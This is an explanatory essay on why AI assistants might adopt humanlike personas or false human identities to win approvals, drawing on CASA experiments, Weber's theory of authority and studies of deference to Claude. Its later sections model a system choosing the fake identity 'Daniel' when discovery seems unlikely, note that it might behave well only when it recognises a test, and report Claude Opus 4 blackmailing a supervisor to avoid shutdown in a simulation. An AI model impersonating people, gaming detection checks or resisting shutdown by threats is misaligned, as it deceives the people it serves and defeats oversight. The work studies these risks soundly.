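# Why capable AI systems might adopt humanlike personas to secure compliance

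## What a persona is and how an AI system comes to have one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer people in the voice of a character, which researchers and companies call a persona. The persona has a name and a fairly steady manner, often describes feelings, and in some products can recall earlier conversations with the user. Many assistants also act on a user's behalf, which often requires someone's approval. Researchers disagree about whether the persona affects what people agree to and whether a capable system would come to use one to gain their agreement.

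An AI assistant that handles invoices for a small firm might need the owner to approve a $4,200 payment to a supplier. It could send a plain message saying that the invoice is due on Friday and matches the purchase order, and asking her to approve or reject the payment. It could send a warm message with the same facts, in which it greets her by her first name, mentions how much it has enjoyed sorting out the accounts with her this spring, and adds that it would be relieved to see this invoice settled. Or it could send the plain message under the name of an invented employee, "Daniel in accounts".

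All three messages make the same request and give the same reasons. The warm message adds a tone and a relationship, but the owner still knows that software wrote it, and what it tells her about the invoice is still true. Daniel's name changes who she thinks is asking. She will probably suppose, wrongly, that an employee has looked at the invoice and would have to answer for a mistake. So the false identity gives her false evidence about the payment itself, which warmth need not do.

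### Terms

In everyday speech, people use several of the relevant words interchangeably, and trust is the hardest of them to define. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) treat it as a willingness to be vulnerable to a partner one cannot monitor, and they separate the trust people show in their behaviour from the trust they report. The table lists the other terms, each with a case in which it occurs without the rest.

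| Term | Meaning | A case on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The character a system presents to people: its name, claimed identity, tone and stated feelings | A parking app called Penny chirpily reads out the tariff and asks for nothing |
| Relational presentation | Behaviour that presents the exchange as a relationship, such as expressing affection or recalling shared history | A nameless, flat-toned payroll tool notes that this is "our eleventh payroll together" |
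| Compliance | Doing what another party asks, whatever the reason | The owner still doubts the invoice but approves it to clear her inbox |
| Persuasion | Changing what someone believes or wants by communicating with them | Delivery records convince her that the firm owes the money, but she decides to pay next month |
| Trust | Willingness to rely on a party one cannot monitor | She lets a tool file her receipts unseen for a year, and it never asks her for anything |
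| Manipulation | Influence that works by getting round a person's judgement, for example through deception or by exploiting a vulnerability | A bare pop-up with a fake countdown panics her into skipping her checks, and she hits "reject" |

If people gave warm assistants more approvals than plain ones, that would show a difference in compliance, but not whether their beliefs had changed or whether the warmth had bypassed their judgement. People also comply with authority, which in the sociologist Max Weber's sense is the likelihood that they will obey commands they regard as legitimate.

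### How a language model gets a persona

These assistants are built on language models, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what this "pre-training" involves with a short story. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, not knowing that he has been seeking the same post for months. Given that opening, a model with no further training had David write a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent what each character knows and wants. A model at this stage has no character of its own and can continue a speech by Barack Obama about as readily as a quarrel on a web forum.

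Developers can get a rudimentary assistant out of such a model by laying out text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model fill in the Assistant's lines. In the next stage, called post-training, they train the model further on such dialogues, reinforcing helpful and accurate answers and discouraging harmful or inaccurate ones. The persona selection model, which gives the paper its title, is the claim that post-training mostly selects and refines one character from the many already learned. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

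Two more layers come from the product. A company that builds on the model (the operator) can write instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, and these may set a name, a tone and topics to avoid. Some products also save notes about the user and insert them into later conversations. An assistant that asks how a daughter's exam went is usually using one of these notes, which the company chose to have the product keep. The recalled history in the warm message about the invoice would depend on the same kind of design decision.

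### Instructed, trained and chosen personas

An instructed persona is one that a user, developer or operator told the system to take on. In 2023 Meta released "AI personas" inside WhatsApp and Instagram. In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) treat these personas as an early case of conversation becoming a means of persuasion. They warn that a chatbot working for a commercial or political campaign could pose as someone the user trusts. That persona would be deceptive but still instructed, because the people running the campaign would have planned the deception.

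A trained persona results from training and product choices and is present by default. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. They attribute this language to the many human characters in the training text. In a stranger example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, though claiming to wear them had no obvious benefit for the model.

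A chosen persona is one the system takes on, without being told to, because it helps the system pursue a goal. Suppose the invoice assistant has to get every invoice approved by the end of the month, and its plain reminders go unanswered. It has no instructions about names. It works out from the owner's email that she answers colleagues faster than software, so it signs the next reminder "Daniel".

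The blazer and Daniel look much alike in a transcript, since both are false claims to be human that nobody asked for, but they depend on different things. Daniel should disappear if the owner's approval stops mattering, or if she turns out to answer software just as fast, whereas "our ancestors" should keep appearing in answers about sugar whatever the system is trying to achieve. Real cases will often be mixtures. An operator asks for a friendly manner, training shapes what the system takes friendly to sound like, and a goal may or may not affect the result.

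### Why people respond socially to machines

This matters largely because people do not treat a talking machine as they treat a cash dispenser. The best-known early sign of this came from ELIZA, a program that conversed by typewriter. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how little the program did. It looked for keywords in the user's sentence, applied a template attached to the keyword and filled in a stock reply. "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you", and the same rule would have worked with any other verb. As a crude form of memory, ELIZA also stored some sentences containing the word "my" and, when a later sentence had no keyword, could bring one back with "earlier you said your" in front.

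Weizenbaum's script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly claim to know nothing. If a therapist responds to a story about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker. He also noted that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In a later book, quoted in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He concluded that a short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

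"Delusional" may be too strong a word for ELIZA's users. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Shrager argues that people constantly build meaning out of partial cues, with one another as much as with machines, and that ELIZA's users did only that. He also argues that Weizenbaum meant the program as a platform for experiments on how people interpret machines. Weizenbaum never ran those experiments, and his surviving evidence of ELIZA's effect on people is mostly anecdotal, with no comparison group. The secretary's request for privacy suggests involvement rather than compliance.

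Controlled experiments came in the 1990s, mainly from Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford. Their thesis, known as "computers are social actors", was that people automatically apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other, without believing that the computer is a person. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) describes people as applying these rules "mindlessly". Reeves and Nass proposed that people evolved to respond socially to social cues before reflecting, because for nearly all of human history only living creatures behaved socially.

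Their 1994 politeness experiment shows the method. People rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does, and the experiment tested whether they would do the same for a computer. Each participant read 20 facts about American culture on a computer, took a 12-question test there, and then read the computer's scoring, which credited everyone with the same eight correct answers and praised the computer's own teaching. One group then rated the computer on the same machine, and another on an identical machine in a different room. The experimenters had removed every humanlike touch they could, and the machine called itself "this computer", never "I". Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with ten people in each group. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave computers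 a dominant or a submissive "personality" by changing the wording but not the information. They reported that their 48 participants responded as they would to people with those personalities.

The politeness result has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and the original scripts, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. A sample of that size would probably have been enough to detect a medium effect, let alone the large one of 1994, but it could have missed a small one. Heyselaar suggests that people respond politely to new technology and do so less as they get used to it. She also raises the possibility that participants today assume all computers share their data, so that both groups were being polite. The scores fit that reading, since both are at the level of the polite group in 1994, but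 Dutch students in 2022 and Stanford students in 1994 may use rating scales differently.

Other replications have also produced weaker results than the original studies. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records as failed a 2020 attempt by Leichtmann and Nitsch to find the politeness effect with a robot. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 study of humanlike wording and found that the wording still made a chatbot seem more socially present, though effects were generally smaller than before. If novelty drives the response, people may respond strongly to language models now but only weakly in ten years. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the effect will hold for language models, partly because they are still new and partly because they give far richer social cues than a desktop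 computer did. This prediction is reasonable, and the desktop result cannot refute it.

A meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues tests the Stanford thesis more broadly, pooling 146 studies that compare a machine partner with a human partner who performed equally well. People relied on the machine about as much as on the human (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations) and were about as ready to adjust to it, which includes taking its advice. They were much less generous towards it, by 0.65 standard deviations, and less inclined to feel guilty about it. So the strong form of the Stanford thesis looks wrong. If these averages carry over to the invoice, "approve this because the figures match" should be nearly as persuasive from known software as from a person, while "approve this as a favour to me" should be much less persuasive. But the literature search ended in February 2024, so most of the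 machines were simpler than current assistants, and the studies compare machines with people, not warm machines with plain ones.

Believing that they are talking to a person changes how people respond, even when the words are the same. *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) describes a Stanford experiment in which everyone had the same scripted conversation, and those who thought their partner was a person did more to build a relationship with it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that text from a language model created more closeness than text from humans, but only when it was labeled as human. Both results are about closeness, and neither experiment asked anyone to approve a payment, but they are still a reason to count evidence about Daniel separately from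 evidence about the warm assistant.

### Three views

One view is that capable systems would choose personas as a means to their goals. A system that needs people's cooperation to reach its goal has a reason to use whatever gets them to cooperate, and human writing is full of evidence that charm and borrowed identities work. The system would not need to care about anyone's affection or to have been built to deceive.

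A rival view holds that training and the market produce personas without a plan. People wrote the text that the models learned from, developers reinforce the answers they prefer, and companies keep the products that customers come back to. A persona that arose this way might still influence people, but nothing in the system would be aiming at that effect.

The remaining view is that competence and information matter more than persona. The owner approves the payment because the invoice matches the order and the assistant has been right before. A personable manner may even reduce compliance. According to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), users may like a personable AI more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic.

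This last view is about whether personas work, while the other two are about where they come from. It is compatible with the view that training and the market produce personas, but it is a problem for the view that systems would choose them, because a capable system would have little reason to adopt a persona that doesn't work. It might adopt one anyway if it had learned from human writing the mistaken belief that charm works.

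The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions of fact:

- With the information held constant, do people approve more requests from a warm or humanlike system than from a plain one, and does a false human identity add anything beyond warmth?
- Does the trust people already have in a colleague or a company pass to a system that speaks through them, and does it count for more than the system's manner?
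- Have systems taken on false identities without being told to, and did those identities come and go with the goal?
- Can a test tell a chosen persona from a trained one, when the model may recognise that it is being tested?

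## Max Weber's theory of authority and whether it fits AI systems

Max Weber (1864–1920) wanted to explain why people carry out orders, often for years and without anyone forcing them. He distinguished obedience to a person from obedience to an office, and an AI system's persona can appeal to either. An invoice assistant with a warm manner relies on a personal tie, while one that calls itself "Daniel in accounts" relies on the authority of the job it claims to hold.

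### Power, authority and the grounds of obedience

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power broadly, as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, on whatever basis. A kidnapper has power, and so does the owner of a village's only well. Authority is narrower because it covers only commands that people regard as legitimate. The book, a 1947 English translation of part of the posthumously published *Economy and Society*, uses "imperative control" for the likelihood of obedience in general, with or without legitimacy.

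For Weber, a person obeys only when the command itself becomes the reason for acting, whatever the person thinks of its content. He gives the example of a bank big enough to push its rivals into a cartel, which has power over them but no authority. It would have authority if its managers could send those rivals orders, expect them to comply regardless of what the orders said, and check that they had.

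By this standard, the owner isn't obeying anyone when she approves a payment because the figures match. Formally, she has authority over the assistant, since she gives it instructions. The assistant would begin to hold authority over her only if she came to approve whatever it submitted because it had submitted it, and believed she was right to do so.

People obey for many reasons. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) named fear of a ruler's vengeance and hope of reward, and elsewhere he added habit, affection and calculation. He thought that custom, advantage and personal loyalty, even together, could not reliably sustain a lasting system of command. Rulers therefore also cultivate a belief in their right to give orders, and Weber sorted authority into three types by the grounds rulers claim for that right.

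| Type | Why people obey | Who carries out the orders | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-rational | They accept that the rules were properly made and that the office-holder may give orders under them | Trained officials with fixed duties, a salary, a career and a superior | Orders that go beyond the powers of the office, which nobody has a duty to obey |
| Traditional | They hold long-standing custom sacred and are loyal to whoever custom puts in charge | Relatives, servants, favourites and vassals who depend on the ruler | A ruler who oversteps the customary limits; people then turn on him but not on the system |
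| Charismatic | They are devoted to a particular person whose powers or character they believe to be exceptional | Disciples whom the leader calls, without salary, rank or career | Long failure, above all failure to benefit the followers |

Weber expected real cases to mix the types. For example, a president chosen by plebiscite can be a charismatic leader who heads a bureaucracy. Rulers of every type need helpers, and *Politics as a Vocation* explains the helpers' loyalty partly by pay and social honour, and their fear of losing them.

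Under legal-rational authority, people obey the rules, and they obey an official only within the limits the rules set. A tax inspector can demand a firm's accounts but not personal favors. Weber's ideal official works without hatred or passion, and therefore without affection or enthusiasm. According to the chapter on bureaucracy in Weber's *Economy and Society* (1978 translation), officials are loyal to the purpose of their office, and this loyalty does not tie them to a person the way a disciple's does.

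Officials also gain power beyond what the rules give them, because they have technical training and know the files. Weber thought that a trained permanent official would usually get his way in the long run against a nominal superior, such as a cabinet minister, who was not a specialist. An AI assistant that has read every invoice a firm has on file has a similar advantage over an owner who looks at the accounts once a month. If the assistant got its way like this, it would do so through its knowledge and would not need a warm manner.

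Traditional authority fits AI systems worst, because it needs a past. Nobody's grandparents deferred to a chatbot.

### What Weber meant by charisma

Weber took the word "charisma" from early Christianity, where it meant a gift of grace. He used it for a quality that leads people to set someone apart and treat them as having superhuman, or at least exceptional, powers. His definition doesn't require the person to really have such powers. Weber's examples include shamans, war heroes and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, though he allowed that Smith might have been a very sophisticated swindler. By this definition, a machine that only appeared wise or good could have charisma if people believed in it.

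*Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues, from a close reading of Weber, that charismatic authority is a social status that depends more on followers' recognition than on any magnetism in the leader. Followers, however, believe they have a duty to recognise the leader, and the leader treats people who hold back as failing in that duty. Weber wrote that followers' devotion grows psychologically out of enthusiasm, or out of despair and hope.

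A charismatic leader also has to keep proving that they have the gift, originally by miracles and later by victories or other successes. Weber gives the example of the Chinese emperor. A drought or flood counted as a sign that the emperor lacked the necessary virtue, and he might have to do public penance or even abdicate.

The disciples of a successful charismatic leader can live on gifts and booty for a while, but most eventually want families and a steady income. Weber thought that pure charisma exists only while a movement is starting, and that it then turns into tradition, or into rules and offices, a process he called routinisation. Routinisation usually becomes visible when the leader disappears and the followers need a successor. They may look for someone with the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists look for the child who is the new Dalai Lama. The leader may have named an heir, or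 the group may come to believe that charisma runs in a family.

Followers may also believe that a ritual such as anointing passes a leader's charisma on to someone else. A priest's powers then no longer depend on the priest's personal qualities, and Weber called this the charisma of office. He added that charisma gives way to routine especially once a leader controls large numbers of people.

Charm alone is not charisma in this sense. Weber named sexual attractiveness and skill in discussion among the kinds of influence that do not amount to authority, although he admitted that the line is blurred. A charming person may get favours from colleagues who feel no duty to obey her.

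Psychologists now often use "charisma" to mean something much closer to charm. Schuller, Amiriparian and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Charisma*, set out a plan for building charismatic AI. They draw on a model of charisma with two components, influence and affability. One sign of affability in the model is often smiling at people. They argue that a machine could seem charismatic by copying the right behaviour. Weber, by contrast, thought charisma could be "awakened" and "tested" but never taught.

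The influence of learned charisma may depend on physical presence. Schuller and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of speaking techniques that leaders can learn, such as metaphors, anecdotes and an animated voice. The techniques improved other people's performance by about half a standard deviation in person but by almost nothing (0.01) in virtual settings. These averages come from only four and six results, and the leaders were human, so they are weak evidence about chatbots. Still, they are a reason not to assume that techniques that work in person also work in text.

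### Robots as charismatic leaders

Gladden (2014), in *The Social Robot as 'Charismatic Leader'*, argued that robots could come to hold charismatic authority over people. He started with the social psychologists French and Raven's "bases of power", which cover every kind of influence, not just legitimate command. Coercive power comes from making threats, reward power from offering benefits, legitimate power from holding an official role, expert power from a reputation for skill, and informational power from controlling what information others get. Referent power comes from being liked or admired, or from others wanting one's approval.

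The invoice assistant could have several of these kinds of power at once. The owner may think it is good at bookkeeping, she may see only the figures it shows her, and she may hate to let it down. A warm persona works mainly through that last feeling, which is the source of referent power. The persona "Daniel in accounts" works more through the role and skills she assumes an accounts employee has.

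Gladden pointed out that people already do what machines tell them, as when a recorded voice asks them to stand clear of the train doors. In such cases they are really obeying the people who installed the machine. He expected robots to acquire referent power of their own, with charismatic authority as one form of it, and he described three types of robot that might do so:

- The "Saint-Martyr" attracts followers by its superior morality. Gladden's main example is a group of robots in the anime series *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex*, which sacrifice themselves to save a human colleague.
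- The "Superintelligence" attracts them by superhuman knowledge, which they find intoxicating and not merely useful. In Iain Banks's Culture novels, people accept vastly intelligent starships as their tacit leaders.
- The "Seducer" works by romantic or sexual allure, like the robot Maria in *Metropolis*, who incites the city's workers to a ruinous revolt.

Most of these examples come from fiction, so they are evidence of what people can imagine following. Superior morality and superhuman knowledge match Weber's definition well, but allure does not, since he expressly denied that sexual attractiveness amounts to authority. In another of Gladden's examples, a nineteenth-century novel, a nobleman leaves his fiancée for an android he knows to be artificial. He is infatuated with the android, but she has authority over him in Weber's sense only if he also obeys her. Maria fits better, but only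 because she goes on to lead the workers.

Gladden also concluded that people will come to obey robot leaders through many small steps, each insignificant, without ever deciding to accept them. They will notice only afterwards that they already obey, he argued. He drew on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who holds that people often trust technology without calculation because it is already part of their social world. Gladden compared the process to the spread of email, which takes up to a quarter of a typical manager's working day, although few managers can remember deciding to let it into their evenings.

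People may plausibly come to rely on an assistant gradually, without noticing. Obedience that develops this way resembles what Weber called discipline, meaning prompt and automatic obedience out of habit. It does not fit his account of charisma, in which disciples know whom they are following and have often given up a good deal to do so. Habitual obedience can also form without a persona, as it does with email.

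A more recent version of the idea concerns belief more than obedience. *Charismatic machines* (Barisione, 2026) argues that generative AI gains authority by giving a convincing performance of understanding, and that people wrongly see it as both humanlike and superhuman. This power is "epistemic", meaning that it shapes what people find credible. An assistant might have a lot of it without being in a position to give anyone orders. Barisione thinks this power is structurally unstable, as Weber thought charisma was.

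### Can a system that is everywhere and soon replaced have charisma?

If a user came to regard an assistant as the disciples Weber describes regarded their prophet, it would be hard to say exactly what the user was devoted to. The same model holds a vast number of separate conversations at once, and its maker soon replaces it. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and by mid-December about 60% of the conversations studied in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) ran on its successor, Sonnet 4.5.

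A large following does not by itself rule out charismatic authority, since Weber counted Napoleon as charismatic. But in Weber's account, a charismatic leader's followers form a community, with disciples who spread the message and rivals who compete for the succession. Most users of an AI assistant never meet as followers. Each has a private version of it, perhaps with its own saved notes, so the result is closer to many separate attachments than to a movement. The service's staff are salaried employees, who are about as far from disciples as Weber's scheme allows.

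Companies replace their AI models every few months, and each replacement raises Weber's succession problem. The company solves it by naming the successor and usually keeping the product's name. If users carry on as before because the new model has the old name, they are attached to something like an office, which successive models fill. Their attachment was to the old model personally if they mourn it and distrust the new one, and in that case it does not transfer to the replacement.

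When a company replaces a model, it can keep the persona's name, tone and saved history, a kind of continuity that a religious movement cannot preserve when its prophet dies. Users might then experience one continuous character, and their personal devotion could outlast any number of replacements. Each new model would still have to prove itself, though, and would make its own mistakes.

Weber's charismatic leader imposes new duties and expects people to accept them because he says so, whereas an AI assistant mostly responds to requests. Even if millions of people admired it, it would not have authority in Weber's sense unless they also felt bound to obey it. A system as a whole is therefore a poor candidate for personal charisma. But charismatic authority depends on recognition by followers, and nothing in Weber's definition prevents an individual user from granting that recognition to a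 machine.

### Authority that rests on computation

Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, argue that Weber's three types of authority cannot account for the opacity of computation, and they add two more, neither of which depends on devotion. "Rational-technical" authority gets its legitimacy from statistical optimisation and claims of objectivity. "Agentic-technical" authority, which they regard as still emerging, belongs to AI agents that plan and act partly on their own, so accountability is spread across people and machines. They developed these ideas by comparing the Catholic Church's treatment of Galileo with how large technology platforms moderate content.

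Rational-technical authority does not depend on how many people a system serves, and it can pass to a replacement. If people defer to a system because it calculates well, they have more reason to defer to a successor with better test results. This kind of authority also does not need a persona, since a first name and a friendly tone do not improve test results.

But it is doubtful how much of this deference reflects authority in Weber's sense. Torkestani and Mansouri describe people as relying heavily on AI while saying they have little trust in it. Someone who uses a route planner because it is quicker than a map does not think the planner has a right to decide the route. Weber accepted that many individuals obey without believing, out of convenience or because they see no alternative, but he held that authority exists only if people treat its claim to legitimacy as valid to a significant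 degree. The surveys that Torkestani and Mansouri cite cover trust, perceived risk and who should oversee AI. To test for authority, researchers would need to ask people whether good calculation gives a system the right to settle a matter.

Weber's theory may not need a new type of authority to cover AI systems in organisations. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that a machine's outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules, even though the machine does not hold authority as a person in a role does. If a firm's policy forbids payments until software has cleared them, a clerk who waits for clearance is obeying the policy, so the authority is still legal-rational.

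*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) also treats AI's legitimacy as an extension of the legal-rational type, but without the accountability Weber assumed. In his bureaucracy, a person can appeal from a lower office to a higher one. AI systems draw their legitimacy from appearing neutral and proving efficient. *The Digital Gorilla* calls these foundations brittle because a single conspicuous failure can destroy trust that an older institution would have saved by reforming itself or changing its leaders. If this is right, computational authority, like charismatic authority, lasts only as long as its successes do.

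These accounts leave open who is seeking the obedience. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) takes up Weber's distinction between a formal right to command and the likelihood that people will actually obey. It argues that an AI agent pursues whatever objective someone has configured and has no interest of its own in securing compliance, so scrutiny should fall on the people who design and configure it. The claim about the agent may well be true, but it gives little reassurance. An assistant whose objective is to get invoices approved would still benefit from the owner's compliance, even if it cares nothing for authority itself.

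Weber's theory suggests that an AI assistant would secure more obedience by claiming a false identity than by being warm, at least where roles and rules are already in place. In a workplace, people mostly obey whoever holds the relevant position, and a position is easy to claim in a text message. A clerk may feel bound to carry out a payment instruction from "the finance director", but liking the accounting software creates no such duty. The false identity should also fail more completely if discovered, because nobody owes obedience to an impostor. These are inferences from Weber's theory, which provides no measurements to support them.

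### How often people treat an assistant as an authority

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment. They use the term for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

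Language models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", on three kinds of potential disempowerment and on four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely. It then summarised each conversation, and the researchers grouped similar summaries and had a model describe each group.

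One of the four amplifying factors is "authority projection", in which a user treats the assistant as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. Saying "you're the expert on this" is mild, and regularly saying "you know better than me" is moderate. Authority projection is severe only if the user explicitly submits to the system or treats it as a sovereign or divine authority. The other factors are emotional attachment, dependency and vulnerability (being in a crisis or under acute stress).

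Severe cases were rare. The most common kind of severe disempowerment potential, distortion of a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds, distortion of value judgements and of actions, each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. Severe authority projection was notably rarer, though still above one in 10,000.

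Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

To study authority projection, Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations by the role the user gave the assistant. Users most often treated it as an expert, mentor or adviser, with titles such as "Sensei". Fairly often, they treated it as an owner or master. In the severe examples, users called themselves its servant or dog, asked permission for routine decisions and said they could not live without it. Less often, users addressed it as a goddess or "Lord", or as a parent or partner. Some also called it "Guru".

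In some of these conversations, the titles are weak evidence that users deferred to the assistant. In the second-largest category, users required the assistant to call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the classifier was meant to find. Other cases came from creative role-play, in which a person may act submissively toward a character without taking its advice on anything. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" case rated "severe" would still count as within one level.

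Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, those with more authority projection more often showed signs that the user had actually been disempowered, such as regretting a message the assistant had drafted. Of the four factors, authority projection and attachment were most strongly associated with these signs. One possible explanation is that people who submit to an assistant are more likely to act on what it tells them. Another is that people in trouble are more likely both to submit and to act rashly.

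The users who spoke of serving a divine being come closest to what Weber called charismatic devotion, and they show that individuals can give a machine something like it. The more common mentor role looks like expert power and fits the view that people defer to competence, although a title such as "Sensei" mixes respect for knowledge with a personal bond.

None of this shows that Claude's persona caused the deference, because every conversation in the sample was with Claude and the study had no plain-spoken version for comparison. Users often started the framing themselves: they gave the assistant its title, asked for commands and kept returning. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs-up ratings than average, which Sharma and colleagues think may reflect a robust human desire to defer. The assistant may have encouraged users by playing along,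 or its warm manner may have prompted the first "Master", but researchers cannot tell from counts of finished conversations whether either happened or whether users arrived looking for someone to obey. To find out, they would have to randomly assign people to a warm or a plain version of the same assistant and compare how many in each group began to defer.

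## The case that a capable system would choose a persona as a means

Weber's theory suggests that a false identity such as "Daniel in accounts" could secure obedience, but it leaves open whether a system would adopt one without being told to. The case that capable systems would do so has four steps:

1. A system with a goal often needs people to do something for it.
2. People do things out of fear, for payment, because an argument convinces them, or out of regard for whoever is asking.
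3. A system that works through text can change who it seems to be cheaply, and can do so separately for each person.
4. A system that picks its actions by their results will therefore sometimes pick a persona.

The conclusion is only that personas are the best means in some of the situations a system meets. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a broader argument of the same form. It holds that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have "instrumental incentives" to seek power over humans, meaning that power would help them achieve their other objectives. An invoice assistant only needs the owner to press "approve", which is much less than power over humans.

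### What a system needs from people, and how it can get it

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what AI agents ask people for, including missing information, login credentials, physical work and approval for irreversible actions. Greater capability won't remove all of these needs. If a firm requires a human to approve each payment, that rule applies however good the software is.

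Some agents may already be hiring people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire human workers. Of 303 jobs on the site, 99 came through channels built for software, although a person could have been behind any of them. The site's records listed the poster's type as "human" for all 99, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them. On such a site, an AI employer would pass as human without choosing a persona.

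A capable system could also use payment or fear, rather than a persona, to secure compliance. In a simulated test described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. A reader commenting on *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that blackmail and bribery are the most effective forms of persuasion because the persuader doesn't have to convince anyone that the request is a good one. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) predicts that some agents will pursue their own objectives and get people to work with them "by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them". The essay doesn't mention personas, though a false identity would be one way of tricking someone.

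If blackmail and bribery really do work best, a persona is only a fallback for a system that has damaging secrets or money to spend. But a bribe takes money and the victim of a threat knows at once that something is wrong, while a friendly reminder is free and gives the owner nothing to report.

A persona is also quick to produce. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers prompted a language model with a detailed backstory, either as a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai or as a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi. Keeping the persona believable took more work. The model replied too fast, never started a conversation and was too consistent to pass for a person, and developers train such models to disclose that they are AI. The researchers built extra software to get round these problems. A system that chose its own persona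 would face the same problems in a long romance but far fewer in a two-line email signed "Daniel", although the training to disclose would still make it harder to pose as a person.

### Weighing compliance against discovery

A formula makes the fourth step more precise. The system chooses the persona *p* with the highest value of

P(comply | *p*) · V − P(found out | *p*) · L

where P(comply | *p*) is the probability that the person does what the system asks when it presents persona *p*, and V is what that compliance is worth to the system. P(found out | *p*) is the probability that the person sees through the persona, and L is what discovery would cost the system.

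Suppose, using invented numbers, that the invoice assistant values an approval at 100 and would lose 100 if the owner saw through it.

| Persona | Chance of approval | Chance of discovery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.30 | 0 | 30 |
| Warm persona | 0.38 | 0.05 | 33 |
| False human identity | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25 |
| False human identity, harder to detect | 0.50 | 0.10 | 40 |

With a 25% risk of discovery, the false identity, "Daniel", gets the most approvals but the lowest score, and the warm persona scores highest by a small margin. "Daniel" takes the lead when the risk falls below 17%, and at 10% it scores far higher than the others, even though the system's goal and the owner's habits are unchanged.

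So a check can deter false identities without catching most of them. In this example, a firm that exposed one "Daniel" in four would make the name too risky to use. But the system would then choose the warm persona over the plain request. It would choose the plain request only if the risk of using the warm persona rose above 8%, and a check on names and job titles would not raise that risk, because everything in a warm message may be true. Discovery of the warm persona would probably also do less damage, since the owner would not have been dealing with an impostor.

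Higher stakes weaken the deterrent. If the approval is worth 300 to the system and everything else stays the same, including the original 25% risk, the plain request scores 90, the warm persona 109 and the false identity 125. A firm that applies the same checks to every request will therefore deter false identities least when the system has the most to gain.

The risk of discovery deters the system only as far as the system perceives it. A check that it doesn't know about may expose "Daniel" as a false name but cannot discourage the system from using it. If the system recognises a test, it may expect to be discovered and behave well, then use the false name in ordinary work where it thinks nobody is looking.

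Two studies of deception, neither of which tested personas, give some support to both halves of the formula. *DecepEval* (2026) measured how often nine models made deceptive reports in tasks that involved using software tools. Eight of the nine deceived most often in the condition that offered them an incentive, which suggests that the value of success matters. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) concerns the consequences of discovery. In its games between AI agents, the Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents never deceived when punishment was visible, but did so 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of the time when it was anonymous. Qwen agents deceived about 21% of the time either way, and DeepSeek agents never did. The formula may therefore describe only some models, and even where it fits, the effect of visible punishment was only a few percentage points.

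### Repeated dealings

The table covers a single request, but an assistant usually deals with the same person for months. If the owner discovers that "Daniel" doesn't exist, she may stop trusting anything the assistant sends her and refuse every later request she would otherwise have approved.

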